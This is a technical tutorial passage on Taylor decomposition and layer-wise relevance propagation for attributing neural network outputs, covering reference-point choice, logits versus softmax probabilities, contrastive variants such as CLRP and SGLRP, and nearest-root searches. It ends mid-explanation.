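# Taylor decomposition for explaining neural network outputs, and how to choose the reference point

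## How a Taylor expansion becomes an explanation, and why it needs a zero

Feature attribution explains a single output of a trained model by giving each input a number for its share in that output. In an image classifier, the inputs are pixels, the output is usually the score of one class, and the numbers can be displayed as a heatmap. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) defines the general task, for a model f and an input x with n variables, as finding n numbers that each measure the numerical effect of one variable on f(x). Taylor decomposition replaces the model with a linear function that matches it at one chosen input, the reference point, and uses that function to calculate each variable's share.

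Neural networks compute their output in layers of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant (its bias) and passes the result z through an activation function. The most common activation is the ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number to a value strictly between 0 and 1. The softmax turns the scores of several classes into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A logit is the score that goes into a sigmoid or softmax. The gradient of an output is the list of its partial derivatives, one per input. Each derivative measures how fast the output changes when only that input changes slightly.

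The output of a linear function with no constant term is easy to divide among its inputs. If f = 2x₁ + 5x₂ and the input is (3, 1), the output is 11, of which 6 comes from x₁ and 5 from x₂. Adding a constant 4 to the function raises the output to 15, but the extra 4 comes from neither input. Most of the trouble with Taylor decomposition starts with constants like this one.

### The expansion and its parts

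For a differentiable function f, an input x and a reference point x̃, the first-order Taylor expansion is

f(x) = f(x̃) + Σ_p ∂f/∂x_p|x̃ · (x_p − x̃_p) + ε

The zero-order term f(x̃) is the function's value at the reference point. Each input has one first-order term, which is the derivative at the reference point multiplied by the difference between the input and its reference value. Taylor decomposition uses these products as the relevances R_p. The remainder ε is the part of the output that the zero-order and first-order terms don't account for.

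Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) illustrate the formula with a cartoon in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*. The function detects buildings, x is a photograph of a building among trees, and the reference point is the same photograph with the building blurred. Subtracting the reference from x leaves only the building, because the trees and sky cancel. The gradient at the reference gives the detector's sensitivity to each pixel, and multiplying it by the difference, pixel by pixel, produces a heatmap confined to the building. A pixel gets relevance only if it differs from the reference and the detector is sensitive to it at the reference point.

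### Why the function should be zero at the reference point

The zero-order term, f(x̃), depends on the reference point as a whole, so it can't be attributed to any particular input. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025), which derives attributions from a short list of required properties, gives this constant an attribution of zero. Suppose f(x) = 10 and f(x̃) = 2. Even with no remainder, the relevances add up to only 8, which leaves 2 units of the output unattributed. This problem disappears if the reference point is a root point, meaning that f(x̃) = 0.

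If the reference is very close to x, the approximation is excellent but explains very little of the output. For example, f = x₁x₂ equals 6 at (2, 3), where its gradient is (3, 2). A small step against the gradient leads to (1.97, 2.98), where the function is still 5.87. Expanding there gives x₁ a relevance of 0.09 and x₂ a relevance of 0.04, with a remainder of 0.0006, so almost all of the 6 is in the zero-order term. Sensitivity analysis scores inputs by their squared derivatives. *Explaining nonlinear classification decisions with deep Taylor decomposition* (Montavon, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2017), the journal version of the same paper, uses this construction to describe sensitivity analysis as a Taylor decomposition whose zero-order term has absorbed nearly all the relevance.

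Part of the score can also go to a constant term inside a network. *A Deep Learning Interpretable Classifier for Diabetic Retinopathy Disease Grading* (2017) linearises each activation function and splits the resulting score into a part that depends on the neuron's input and a constant that belongs to the layer. The constant is zero for the ReLU, but for a sigmoid linearised at z = 3, where the output is 0.95, it is 0.82.

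One way around this is to explain the difference f(x) − f(x̃) instead of f(x). Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both do this. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input to x, while DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline backward through the layers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that both methods preserve the same total but distribute it differently. The arithmetic works with any baseline, but an explanation of a difference means little to someone who cannot tell what the baseline represents.

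We also have to decide what a zero output means. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) assumes a classifier whose output is above zero for yes and below zero for no. Its root points lie on the decision boundary, where the classifier is maximally uncertain, so relevance measures what moved the output away from zero in either direction. Montavon and colleagues assume a function that is never negative, and its zero means that the object is absent. Explanations based on these two zeros answer different questions, and an image halfway between two classes is a poor example of an image without the object.

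### Why a zero is not enough

Expanding around a root point removes the zero-order term, but the remainder can still be any size. It contains the squares, products and higher powers of the displacements. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026), a mathematical primer, gives the usual condition for neglecting these terms, which is that the step from the expansion point must be very small. However, the function determines how far the nearest zero is from x, and that distance may not be small. The reference must be a zero that is close enough to x for a linear approximation to be reasonably accurate between the two points.

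Even a nearby root can be useless. The function f = x² has a single root, at 0, where its derivative is also 0. At x = 3, a first-order expansion around this root assigns no relevance to x and leaves the full value of 9 in the remainder. Functions that are never negative, the kind Montavon and colleagues consider, have this problem at every root where they are smooth, because such a root is a minimum and the gradient there is zero. ReLU networks avoid the problem because they can have roots where they are not smooth. For example, max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) equals 4 at (2, 3), and its gradient just on the active side of the boundary is (1, 1). Expanding around the root (0, 1) with this gradient assigns 2 to each input and leaves no remainder.

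*Interpreting the predictions of neural network classification* (2026) describes a direct way to measure how large the remainder is in a trained classifier. The test expands the classifier around every point of its training set and stops the series after the first, second or third order. It then compares the result with the exact output at various distances from the expansion point, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. The test was meant to justify ignoring everything beyond second order. It offers weaker support for a first-order Taylor decomposition, which also discards the second-order terms that the analysis keeps.

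Montavon and colleagues discard the higher-order terms for convenience, as they acknowledge. Most of these terms involve several pixels at once, which makes it hard to decide which pixels to assign them to.

### Conservation and positivity

Two properties serve as minimum standards for a heatmap. In the definitions of Montavon and colleagues, a heatmap is *conservative* if the relevances add up to the output for every input x:

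Σ_p R_p(x) = f(x)

A heatmap is *positive* if no relevance is below zero, R_p(x) ≥ 0 for every x and every pixel p. A heatmap with both properties is *consistent*. When f(x) = 0, a consistent heatmap must be blank, because it has no negative relevance to cancel any positive relevance.

A Taylor decomposition at a root point is conservative exactly when the remainder is zero. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of rules that pass relevance backward from each layer to the one below, aims at the same total by keeping the sum constant at every step. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that if every layer conserves relevance, so does the whole network. In practice the sum can still shrink, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) attributes the loss to relevance absorbed by biases and by small constants added for numerical stability.

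These standards are weak, as Montavon and colleagues show with two heatmaps that meet them but that anybody would reject. One spreads the output evenly, giving each of the image's d pixels f(x)/d. The other gives everything to the first pixel. For an image of 100 pixels and an output of 10, the first heatmap assigns 0.1 to every pixel, and the second assigns 10 to a single corner pixel. Both heatmaps are conservative and positive for every image, even though neither depends on where the object is.

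Positivity can even favour the worse of two decompositions. Bach and colleagues discuss two ways of dividing the output of a linear classifier. Suppose one input contributes 5 and the other −2, for an output of 3. Reporting the contributions directly gives (5, −2), while dividing the 3 in proportion to their absolute sizes gives roughly (2.14, 0.86). Both add up to 3, but only the proportional version satisfies positivity, and it does so by giving positive relevance to an input that lowered the score. For this reason, Bach and colleagues allow negative relevance, which they treat as evidence against the class. Requiring positivity assumes that the model contains no such evidence, which seems a lot to assume about an arbitrary classifier.

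So choosing an explanation requires a criterion besides the sum. In Taylor decomposition, that criterion is the reference point. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) instead considers all the backward flows that conserve relevance and selects the one closest, in relative entropy, to a flow derived from the network's forward activations. The paper also points out that any method of this type has a limit, because dividing up an output is different from predicting how it would respond if an input changed.

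### One function, several roots

The product f = x₁x₂ is small enough to check by hand. Its expansion is exact once the second-order term is written out:

x₁x₂ = x̃₁x̃₂ + x̃₂(x₁ − x̃₁) + x̃₁(x₂ − x̃₂) + (x₁ − x̃₁)(x₂ − x̃₂)

The last product is the remainder. At the input (2, 3) the output is 6, and different reference points divide it as follows.

| Reference point | Zero-order term | Relevance of x₁ | Relevance of x₂ | Remainder |
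|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| (1, 1.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The points (0, 3) and (2, 0) are both roots, leave no remainder, and give conservative and positive relevances, but (0, 3) assigns all 6 units to the first input and (2, 0) assigns them all to the second. Each point switches off one input and leaves the other alone, and because the output is a product, switching off either input reduces it to zero. At the origin, the gradient is (0, 0), so all 6 units land in the remainder and the expansion explains nothing, even though having every input off looks like the most natural reference.

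No root of this function gives both inputs a share of the relevance, because every root lies on one of the two axes, and on each axis one of the derivatives is zero. The halfway point (1, 1.5) treats the inputs equally, but it is not a root, and its two relevances add up to only half the output. Averaging the results from (0, 3) and (2, 0) would give (3, 3). Bach and colleagues allow averaging when several roots are equally near, but here (0, 3) is 2 units from the input and (2, 0) is 3 units away. A search for the nearest root therefore assigns all the relevance to x₁, because x₁ happens to be the smaller number.

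The disagreement comes from the product term, which other attribution methods also have to divide among its inputs. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2020) show in *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* that integrated gradients splits a second-order product term equally between its two inputs. Their 2023 paper has a richer example, a classifier that recognises study rooms by the function 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 if it is absent. With all three present, the output is 5. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides the 2 from the product term equally among the three objects, so the book receives 3.67 and the desk and lamp 0.67 each. Occlusion, which removes one object at a time and records the drop in output, gives the book 5 and the desk and lamp 2 each, which adds up to 9 rather than 5.

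Deng and colleagues list low approximation error, correct assignment of contributions and an unbiased baseline as separate requirements for a good attribution. The table supports separating them, since (0, 3) and (2, 0) both have zero approximation error, so we can't use the error to choose between them. A root has to exist, and choosing one requires a criterion from outside the expansion.

### Where the method came from

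Economists met the problem first. The Oaxaca decomposition, which splits the pay gap between two groups, is named after Oaxaca (1973), *Male-Female Wage Differentials in Urban Labor Markets*. As *An Oaxaca Decomposition for Nonlinear Models* (Bazen, Joutard and Magdalou, 2016) explains, the analyst fits a separate linear wage equation to each group, then splits the gap in average pay into a part due to different characteristics and a part due to different returns on the same characteristics, and only the second part can indicate discrimination.

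Suppose men average 10 years of experience and earn 2 for each year, while women average 8 years and earn 1.5 for each. Average pay is then 20 for men and 12 for women, a gap of 8. If men's two extra years are valued at the men's rate, they explain 2 × 2 = 4 of the gap and leave 4 unexplained. At the women's rate, they explain 3 and leave 5. Bazen and colleagues call this an index number problem, in which the size of each part depends on the reference group and there is generally no unique answer.

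Bazen and Joutard (2013), in *The Taylor Decomposition*, showed that Oaxaca's formula is a first-order Taylor expansion. In the example, the explained part of 4 comes from expanding the men's wage equation around the women's average experience. There is no remainder because the equation is linear. They extended the idea to nonlinear models, including the probit model of yes-or-no choices, and found that these always leave a remainder unless the analyst picks an ad hoc or tautological basis for the comparison. In a 2016 paper with Magdalou, they removed the remainder by replacing the derivative at one point with its average along the straight line between the two groups' means. Machine-learning researchers call this formula integrated gradients. For x₁x₂, on the line from (0, 0) to (2, 3), the derivative with respect to x₁ averages 1.5 and the derivative with respect to x₂ averages 1, which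 gives each input a relevance of 3.

Researchers in image classification came to Taylor expansions through the gradient. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) expanded a class score around the image I, which gave the linear approximation w·I + b, and ranked pixels by the magnitude of the gradient w. (Montavon and colleagues later described this method as multiplying the gradient by the image, but the 2013 paper uses only the magnitude.) The values in the resulting maps do not add up to the score and were not designed to. The maps could still be used to locate objects. With boxes drawn from them, the method had a 46.4% error rate in the localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet challenge, against 29.9% for the winner, although its training had included no information about where objects were.

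Bach and colleagues objected that the derivative at x has no direct relation to the value f(x), and that following it may lead to a local optimum of the function instead of a nearby decision boundary. They expanded around a root close to the image but left the choice of root open. The same paper introduced LRP, which needs no reference point, and Montavon and colleagues then tried to justify rules like LRP's with a separate Taylor decomposition at every neuron. All of this requires an output that can be zero, but sigmoid and softmax probabilities never reach zero.

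## Choosing the output to explain when the network ends in a sigmoid or softmax

Most classifiers output a probability, which Montavon and colleagues list among the quantities their function f could measure. However, a sigmoid or softmax probability never reaches zero, so it has no root point to expand around.

### Why a probability has no root

For any finite z, e^(−z) is a finite positive number, so the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is always above zero. The softmax probability of class c, computed from the logits z_k of all the classes, is

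p_c = e^(z_c) / Σ_k e^(z_k)

The numerator is positive and the denominator is finite, so p_c is positive. Because a trained network turns every finite input into finite logits, a search for the nearest root would never end.

Settling for a reference point where the probability is nearly zero doesn't help, because the sigmoid is almost flat there. For example, suppose z = 3, which gives p = 0.953. If we expand around z̃ = −10, the probability and the slope are both about 0.000045. Multiplying the slope by the distance of 13 gives a first-order term of 0.0006, which leaves 0.952 of the 0.953 in the remainder.

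The logarithm of the probability is another candidate, since classifiers usually learn by minimising −log p. But log p is zero only at p = 1, which requires an infinite logit, so it is negative at every finite input. Even if the network could reach p = 1, that point would represent complete certainty that the object is present, the opposite of what a root should represent. A confident prediction also leaves little to divide among the inputs, since log p is only −0.049 at p = 0.953.

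### Outputs that can be zero

Each of the following outputs can reach zero, but their relevances divide up different things.

| Output to explain | Zero when | What the relevances divide up |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid logit, z | p = ½ | the evidence for yes over no |
| Probability measured from ½, p − ½ | p = ½ | the rise in probability above an even chance |
| One softmax logit, z_c | no fixed probability | the score of class c, including evidence it shares with other classes |
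| Difference of two logits, z_c − z_k | p_c = p_k | the preference for c over k |
| Log-odds, log(p_c/(1 − p_c)) | p_c = ½ | the preference for c over all other classes together |

For a single sigmoid output p, the logit is z = log(p/(1 − p)). It is zero at p = ½, the decision boundary, where Bach and colleagues wanted their root points to lie. Montavon and colleagues' method requires a function that is never negative. max(0, z) would meet this requirement and give the same relevances as z wherever p > ½.

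At the input (1, 1), the classifier z = 2x₁ + x₂ has a logit of z = 3 and a sigmoid output of p = 0.953. The shortest path to the decision boundary, z = 0, runs opposite to the gradient, (2, 1). Points on this path have the form (1 − 2t, 1 − t) and a logit of 3 − 5t, which reaches zero at t = 0.6, so the nearest root is (−0.2, 0.4). The two inputs differ from the root by 1.2 and 0.6. Multiplying these differences by the weights gives relevances of 2.4 and 0.6, which add up to the logit of 3 with no remainder.

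Expanding p around the same point works less well. The slope of the sigmoid at z = 0 is 0.25, so the gradient of p is (0.5, 0.25) and the relevances are 0.6 and 0.15. With the zero-order term of 0.5, they add up to 1.25, which is impossible for a probability. The actual value of p is 0.953, so the remainder is −0.297. Explaining p − ½ instead removes the zero-order term but leaves the same remainder, because the relevances still add up to 0.75 while p − ½ is only 0.453.

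The relevances are in the ratio 4:1 in both cases because, by the chain rule, the gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of z. At any fixed reference point, replacing the logit with the probability therefore multiplies every relevance by the same number. The choice between them doesn't affect which pixels matter most, at least when there is one sigmoid output.

The scale matters when we compare heatmaps. At (2, 2) the logit is 6, and expanding it around its nearest root gives relevances of 4.8 and 1.2, twice those at (1, 1). The probability only rises from 0.953 to 0.998. Expanding the probability around the same root gives first-order terms that add up to 1.5, about three times the 0.498 by which it exceeds ½. Gradient × input, which multiplies each input by the output's derivative at the input itself, gives totals that are too small. When applied to the probability, its total falls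 from 0.136 at (1, 1) to 0.015 at (2, 2), even though the classifier is more certain at (2, 2).

For this reason *Deep Relevance Regularization* (2019), which describes a method for classifying tumours from mass spectrometry data, recommends logits over softmax scores. The method adds a penalty during training that pushes the relevance maps to be sparse. With two classes, the gradient of the probability is

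∇p₁ = p₁(1 − p₁)(∇z₁ − ∇z₂)

and the first factor vanishes as p₁ approaches 0 or 1. A penalty based on probabilities would therefore fall hardest on samples near 50% and barely touch the ones the network is sure of. That is the wrong way round for training, where the easy samples can afford a stricter penalty and the hard ones need more freedom.

Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, explain both the logits and the softmax probabilities of small ReLU networks, most of them trained on tables of measurements. Their method, Re3, finds which ReLUs are active for a given input and collapses the network into a single linear function, Ax + D, which holds for every input that activates the same ReLUs. Each logit is then exactly the sum of one term per feature and a constant from D. The softmax of a linear function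 isn't linear, so dividing a probability among the features takes a further rule that the linear map doesn't supply, although Barua and colleagues describe their contributions to the probability as exact too.

### What one softmax logit leaves out

With more than two classes, the standard procedure in LRP is to explain the highest logit. But the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, because adding a constant a to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by e^a, which cancels. Logits of (5, 2, 0) and (105, 102, 100) therefore produce identical probabilities, but a conservative explanation of the first logit distributes 5 units of relevance in one case and 105 in the other. The zero of a single softmax logit is also arbitrary, because a class with a logit of zero can have any probability.

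The added amount can even depend on the input. For example, suppose a classifier with two classes has logits z₁ = 2x₁ + 5x₂ and z₂ = 5x₂, and the input is (1, 1). The difference between the logits is 2x₁, so p₁ is 0.881 whatever the value of x₂. But expanding z₁ around the origin, where it is zero, attributes 2 to x₁ and 5 to x₂, which makes x₂ look like the main reason for the decision. In an image classifier, x₂ could be fur, which raises the scores for wolf and husky equally. The heatmap for wolf would highlight the fur, even though it doesn't help distinguish the two.

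Explaining a logit can also miss a feature that affects the probability. With z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = −3x₂, the input (1, 1) gives logits of 1 and −3 and a probability of 0.982 for the first class. Setting x₂ to zero lowers this probability to 0.731. An explanation of z₁ assigns no relevance to x₂, because x₂ affects the probability only by lowering z₂.

This second mistake matters in *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli, 2024), which uses heatmaps to train classifiers to ignore backgrounds. One application is detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays, where images of different diseases often come from different hospitals and a network can learn to recognise the hospital. Training penalises any relevance that falls on the background. If a background mark lowers the losing logits, it makes the network more confident without appearing in the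 heatmap of the winning logit, so the penalty misses it.

The original version of Bassi and colleagues' network computed a heatmap for every class, so training time grew with the number of classes. Starting the backward pass from all the logits at once needs only one heatmap, but they point out that positive relevance from one logit can then cancel negative relevance from another, which makes the background look less influential than it is. One of their new designs avoids both problems by explaining the log-odds of the class with the lowest logit. They credit the idea of using log-odds to earlier work on LRP, which proposed it to make heatmaps more specific to a class.

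### Differences and log-odds

The simplest repair is to subtract one logit from another. Since log p_c = z_c − log Σ_j e^(z_j), and log p_k contains the same sum, the sum disappears from the difference:

z_c − z_k = log(p_c / p_k)

This difference is zero when the two classes are equally probable, and adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change it. In the two examples above, expanding it around the origin gives relevances of (2, 0) and (1, 3), so the shared evidence cancels and the evidence against the competitor appears. The drawback is that somebody has to choose the competitor. Explaining why an image is a zebra and not a horse should highlight the stripes, while explaining why it is a zebra and not a bus could highlight almost any part of the animal.

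The log-odds avoid that choice by comparing class c with everything else. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) derives them from the softmax formula. The probability of all the other classes together is 1 − p_c, and dividing p_c by it cancels the common denominator, so

log(p_c / (1 − p_c)) = z_c − log Σ_{k≠c} e^(z_k)

Moving z_c inside the logarithm turns this into a function of logit differences alone:

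log(p_c / (1 − p_c)) = −log Σ_{k≠c} e^(−(z_c − z_k))

The right-hand side is a soft minimum. The smallest difference gives the largest term in the sum, so the result is close to the lead over the strongest competitor. With logits of (5, 2, 0), the first class leads by 3 and by 5, and its log-odds are 2.87. The derivative of the log-odds is 1 with respect to z_c and −p_k/(1 − p_c) with respect to a competitor's logit z_k, where p_k/(1 − p_c) is that competitor's share of the remaining probability. In this example, the stronger competitor's share is 0.88 and the other's is 0.12.

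The derivation in *Five Points to Check* also covers experiments that accept several classes as correct. The log-odds are then the log-sum-exp of the accepted logits (the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials) minus the log-sum-exp of the rest. This would be useful for explaining why a network that distinguishes dozens of dog breeds classifies an image as a dog of any breed.

One drawback of log-odds is that they are zero at p_c = ½, which is the decision boundary only when there are two classes. Suppose a network has 1,000 classes and the top class's logit is 5 higher than each of the others. Its probability is still only 0.13, because the probabilities of the other 999 classes add up, and its log-odds are −1.91. A conservative explanation of the top class would then have to distribute a negative total. Another drawback is that in single precision, when the logits of two classes differ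 by 18, the larger p rounds to exactly 1 and log(p/(1 − p)) becomes infinite, so it is safer to compute the log-odds from the logits.

The soft minimum also isn't linear in the logits, so propagating relevance from it back to the logits can leave a remainder. Multiplying the logits (5, 2, 0) by their derivatives gives 5 − 0.88 × 2 − 0.12 × 0 = 3.24, which is 0.37 more than the log-odds. This gap is the entropy of the competitors' shares, a measure of how evenly they divide the remaining probability. A difference of two logits is linear, so LRP can start with z_c at one output and −z_k at the other, and the two sum exactly to the difference being explained.

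### Starting the backward pass from a contrast

The shared-evidence problem occurs in real networks. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) applied LRP to AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet, three image classifiers trained on ImageNet. For each image, they made heatmaps for the three most probable classes and for ten drawn at random from the top hundred. The heatmaps for each image were almost identical. For a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the zebra and elephant heatmaps each highlighted both animals.

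Gu and colleagues blame the parts of the network that all classes share. Relevance can only pass through neurons that were active. At a max-pooling layer, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, it goes only to the neuron that supplied the maximum. The input fixes these paths whichever class is chosen, so changing the class changes the amounts of relevance but hardly changes where it goes. The rule they used above the first layer also passes relevance only along positive weights, which removes much of the evidence against a class before any comparison.

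Their remedy, contrastive LRP (CLRP), makes a second heatmap for the opposite of the target class, subtracts it from the first and sets negative values to zero. They build the opposite in two ways. One gives the target's score z_t to the other N − 1 classes in equal parts. The other keeps the target neuron but reverses the signs of its incoming weights, so that relevance flows along the connections that counted against the class. LRP's rules are linear in the relevance they receive, so the first version amounts to a single backward pass with these starting values:

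R_t = z_t and R_k = −z_t/(N − 1) for every other class k

In one test, Gu and colleagues found the most relevant point in each heatmap, replaced the 9 × 9 patch around it with average pixel values, and measured the drop in the target neuron's activation. They averaged the drop over ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

| Network | Random patch | LRP | CLRP, other classes | CLRP, reversed weights | Guided Backpropagation |
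|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.077 | 0.162 | 0.209 | 0.203 | 0.184 |
| VGG16 | 0.081 | 0.371 | 0.384 | 0.391 | 0.448 |

On AlexNet, the contrast improves on plain LRP by more than a quarter, but on VGG16 by about 5% at best. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back, does better than both versions of CLRP on VGG16, even though Gu and colleagues class it among the methods whose maps don't depend on the class. Because such a method can beat CLRP, the test mostly measures whether the map finds the main object and is weak evidence about telling classes apart. Gu and colleagues also tested whether the strongest parts of each map fell inside the object's bounding box. CLRP beat LRP at every threshold, though Guided Backpropagation again had an advantage on VGG16 at high thresholds.

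The equal penalty in CLRP takes no account of what is in the picture. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, construct a small network in which it goes wrong. One hidden neuron has a strong connection to the target class, but penalties from two other classes reduce its relevance to zero, and the relevance ends up on the wrong input. Their method, SGLRP, uses the derivatives of the target's softmax probability as starting values:

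R_t = p_t(1 − p_t) and R_k = −p_t p_k for every other class k

Suppose the target class has a probability of 0.7 and the other two classes have 0.29 and 0.01. SGLRP starts with 0.21 for the target and −0.203 and −0.007 for the others, so nearly all of the penalty goes to the class with probability 0.29. If the target's logit is 6, CLRP starts with 6, −3 and −3, so it penalises the other two classes equally despite their different probabilities.

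Dividing SGLRP's starting values by p_t(1 − p_t) gives 1 for the target and −p_k/(1 − p_t) for each competitor, which are the derivatives of the log-odds. Because the backward rules are linear, this division only rescales the map. SGLRP therefore produces the same map, up to scale, as a pass that starts from the log-odds gradient. Iwana and colleagues scale the map to its own maximum for display, which removes the vanishing factor that *Deep Relevance Regularization* warned about.

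SGLRP was tested on VGG16 by masking the most relevant patch, at widths from 1 to 9 pixels, and recording the change in the target's probability. With the correct class as the target, SGLRP produced larger drops than LRP or CLRP at every width. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with a coarse class-specific map from a late layer, did slightly better than SGLRP at widths of 5 pixels or more.

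The more informative test used the second most probable class as the target, which is often a different object in the same image. SGLRP came first at every width, and Guided Grad-CAM fell behind CLRP. Masking the patch selected using plain LRP increased the target's probability. LRP had probably highlighted the main object, and covering it helped the second class by weakening its competitor. This is a measurable case of the shared-evidence problem and the best evidence here for starting from a contrast. The test somewhat favors SGLRP, though, because it scores a change in probability and SGLRP starts from the derivatives of that probability. If masking a patch lowered every logit equally, the patch would score zero, however much it contributed to the target's logit.

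Iwana and colleagues report that SGLRP also produces poor maps when the object fills the whole image or is only a minor part of it. An example of the second case is a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", where the penalties from the other classes outweigh the target. In their version of the bounding-box test, Guided Grad-CAM was more accurate than SGLRP until the map included about 67% of its positive pixels, after which SGLRP was more accurate.

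Both contrastive methods, CLRP and SGLRP, also give up conservation. Their starting values sum to zero by design, so a pass that loses no relevance delivers a total of zero to the pixels. Setting the negative values to zero then leaves a positive total that matches neither the logit nor the probability. SGLRP's starting values are also rates of change, not amounts of output. These maps can show where the evidence for one class exceeds the evidence for others, but a pixel's relevance is not a share of any quantity. Starting from z_c and −z_k instead provides both the contrast and a meaningful sum, z_c − z_k, but requires choosing a competing class k.

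### Contrasts in language models

The choice of output matters more in language models, because their final softmax covers a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). After "The dogs near the gate", a model may raise the logits of both "are" and "is" because a verb should come next. An explanation of the logit for "are" mixes the reason for expecting a verb with the reason for expecting a plural. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) therefore explains the difference between the logits of the predicted verb form and the form with the opposite grammatical number.

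This target lets us check the explanation against grammar. If the model has used the right information, the relevance should fall on the verb's subject, here "dogs" rather than the nearer "gate". Arras and colleagues collected about 29,000 natural sentences, used a parser to find each subject, and tested several attribution methods on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 models. They scored only the sentences in which the model chose the correct verb form. One measure was how often the subject contained at least one of the two most relevant tokens. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the best method did this in 88% of sentences, Gradient × input in 37%, and random relevances in 24%. On the smallest GPT-2 model, Gradient × input scored 26%, slightly below chance for that model.

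So even a well-chosen contrast gives a poor explanation if the method divides it poorly among the inputs. The experiment gave every method the same logit difference to explain, so its scores don't show how much worse the single logit would have been. Subject–verb agreement is also an unusually convenient case, because grammar determines which alternative to compare against. When a model picks a word in the middle of an open-ended answer, there may be hundreds of plausible alternatives. Log-odds against the entire vocabulary then have the same problem as with the 1,000 classes, because a token can be far more likely than any other and still have a probability well below ½.

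## Choosing a reference point for the whole network

Even when a network's output can reach zero, Taylor decomposition requires choosing a specific point where it does. A network with thousands of input variables usually has infinitely many such points, and the choice affects how the output is divided among the variables. Montavon and colleagues suggest choosing the point closest to the input being explained.

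### The nearest root

The nearest root x̃ is the solution to this problem:

minimise ‖ξ − x‖² subject to f(ξ) = 0 and ξ ∈ 𝒳

Here ξ is a candidate input, ‖ξ − x‖² is the sum of the squared differences between ξ and x, and 𝒳 is the set of allowed inputs, such as images whose pixel values all lie between black and white.

Changing the sky in the building photograph would increase the distance without lowering the detector's output. The nearest root should therefore have the same sky as the photograph and differ only in what made the output positive.

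The nearest root also makes every relevance non-negative, provided that f has a non-zero gradient there and the limits of 𝒳 don't get in the way. The line from x to the closest point on a smooth surface meets the surface at a right angle. The gradient of f is also at right angles to the surface f = 0, so x − x̃ = c∇f(x̃) for some number c. Between x̃ and x the function stays positive, because a zero on the way would be a nearer root. It therefore rises as we leave x̃ towards x, which makes c positive. The relevance of input p is then

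R_p = ∂f/∂x_p|x̃ · (x_p − x̃_p) = c · (∂f/∂x_p|x̃)²

Using the nearest root as the reference point doesn't guarantee conservation. For example, f = x₁² + x₂² − 1 equals 24 at (3, 4), and its roots form a circle of radius 1. The nearest root is (0.6, 0.8), where the gradient is (1.2, 1.6). The relevances are 2.88 and 5.12, which add up to only 8 and leave 16 in the remainder.

The set of allowed inputs can also change the relevances. For the classifier z = 2x₁ + x₂, the nearest root to (1, 1) was (−0.2, 0.4), which gave relevances of 2.4 and 0.6. If the inputs are brightnesses that can't be negative, that root is not a possible input. The only allowed root is the origin, and expanding there gives relevances of 2 and 1, which also add up to 3.

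### Why the search fails in deep networks

Finding the nearest root of a deep network takes an iterative search that evaluates the function and its gradient many times for each image. Montavon and colleagues also point out that the problem may be non-convex. In that case, the search can stop at a root that is closer to the image than neighbouring roots but much farther from it than the nearest one, or it can fail to find a root at all. In their experiment, they instead used the nearest point where the output was below a tenth of its original value.

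A successful search for a root can be just as unhelpful. Neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are changes to the input that are too small to notice but alter the output greatly. The root can therefore be so close to the image that the difference between them is uninterpretable. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) lists this problem among the reasons Montavon and colleagues gave against expanding the whole network.

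So small a change can be enough because an image has so many inputs. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528. Suppose a linear classifier gives each input a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and the image a score of 7.5. The nearest root changes every input by 7.5/(150,528 × 0.01), or about 0.005. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, that is slightly more than the step between adjacent levels in an ordinary image file with 256 levels, so the root looks identical to the original. The relevances add up to 7.5, but each input gets only about 0.00005. Montavon and colleagues gave such an evenly spread heatmap as an example of a useless explanation.

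The nearest root removes the network's response to the object but may leave the object in the image. Restricting 𝒳 to natural-looking images might rule out such roots, but explaining the classifier would then require a good model of natural images.

Gradients cause another problem. Sixt and Landgraf quote a later argument by Montavon and colleagues that a deep network's output is generally accurate but its gradient is noisy. Taylor decomposition multiplies every difference by a gradient from a single point, so any noise in that gradient carries over into the heatmap.

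Sixt and Landgraf think the more general problem is the size of the linear regions, the sets of inputs within which a ReLU network has one constant gradient. Their number can grow exponentially with depth in the worst case, leaving each one tiny. An expansion is exact if its reference point is in the same region as x, but that region may not contain a root. Consider this function of one input:

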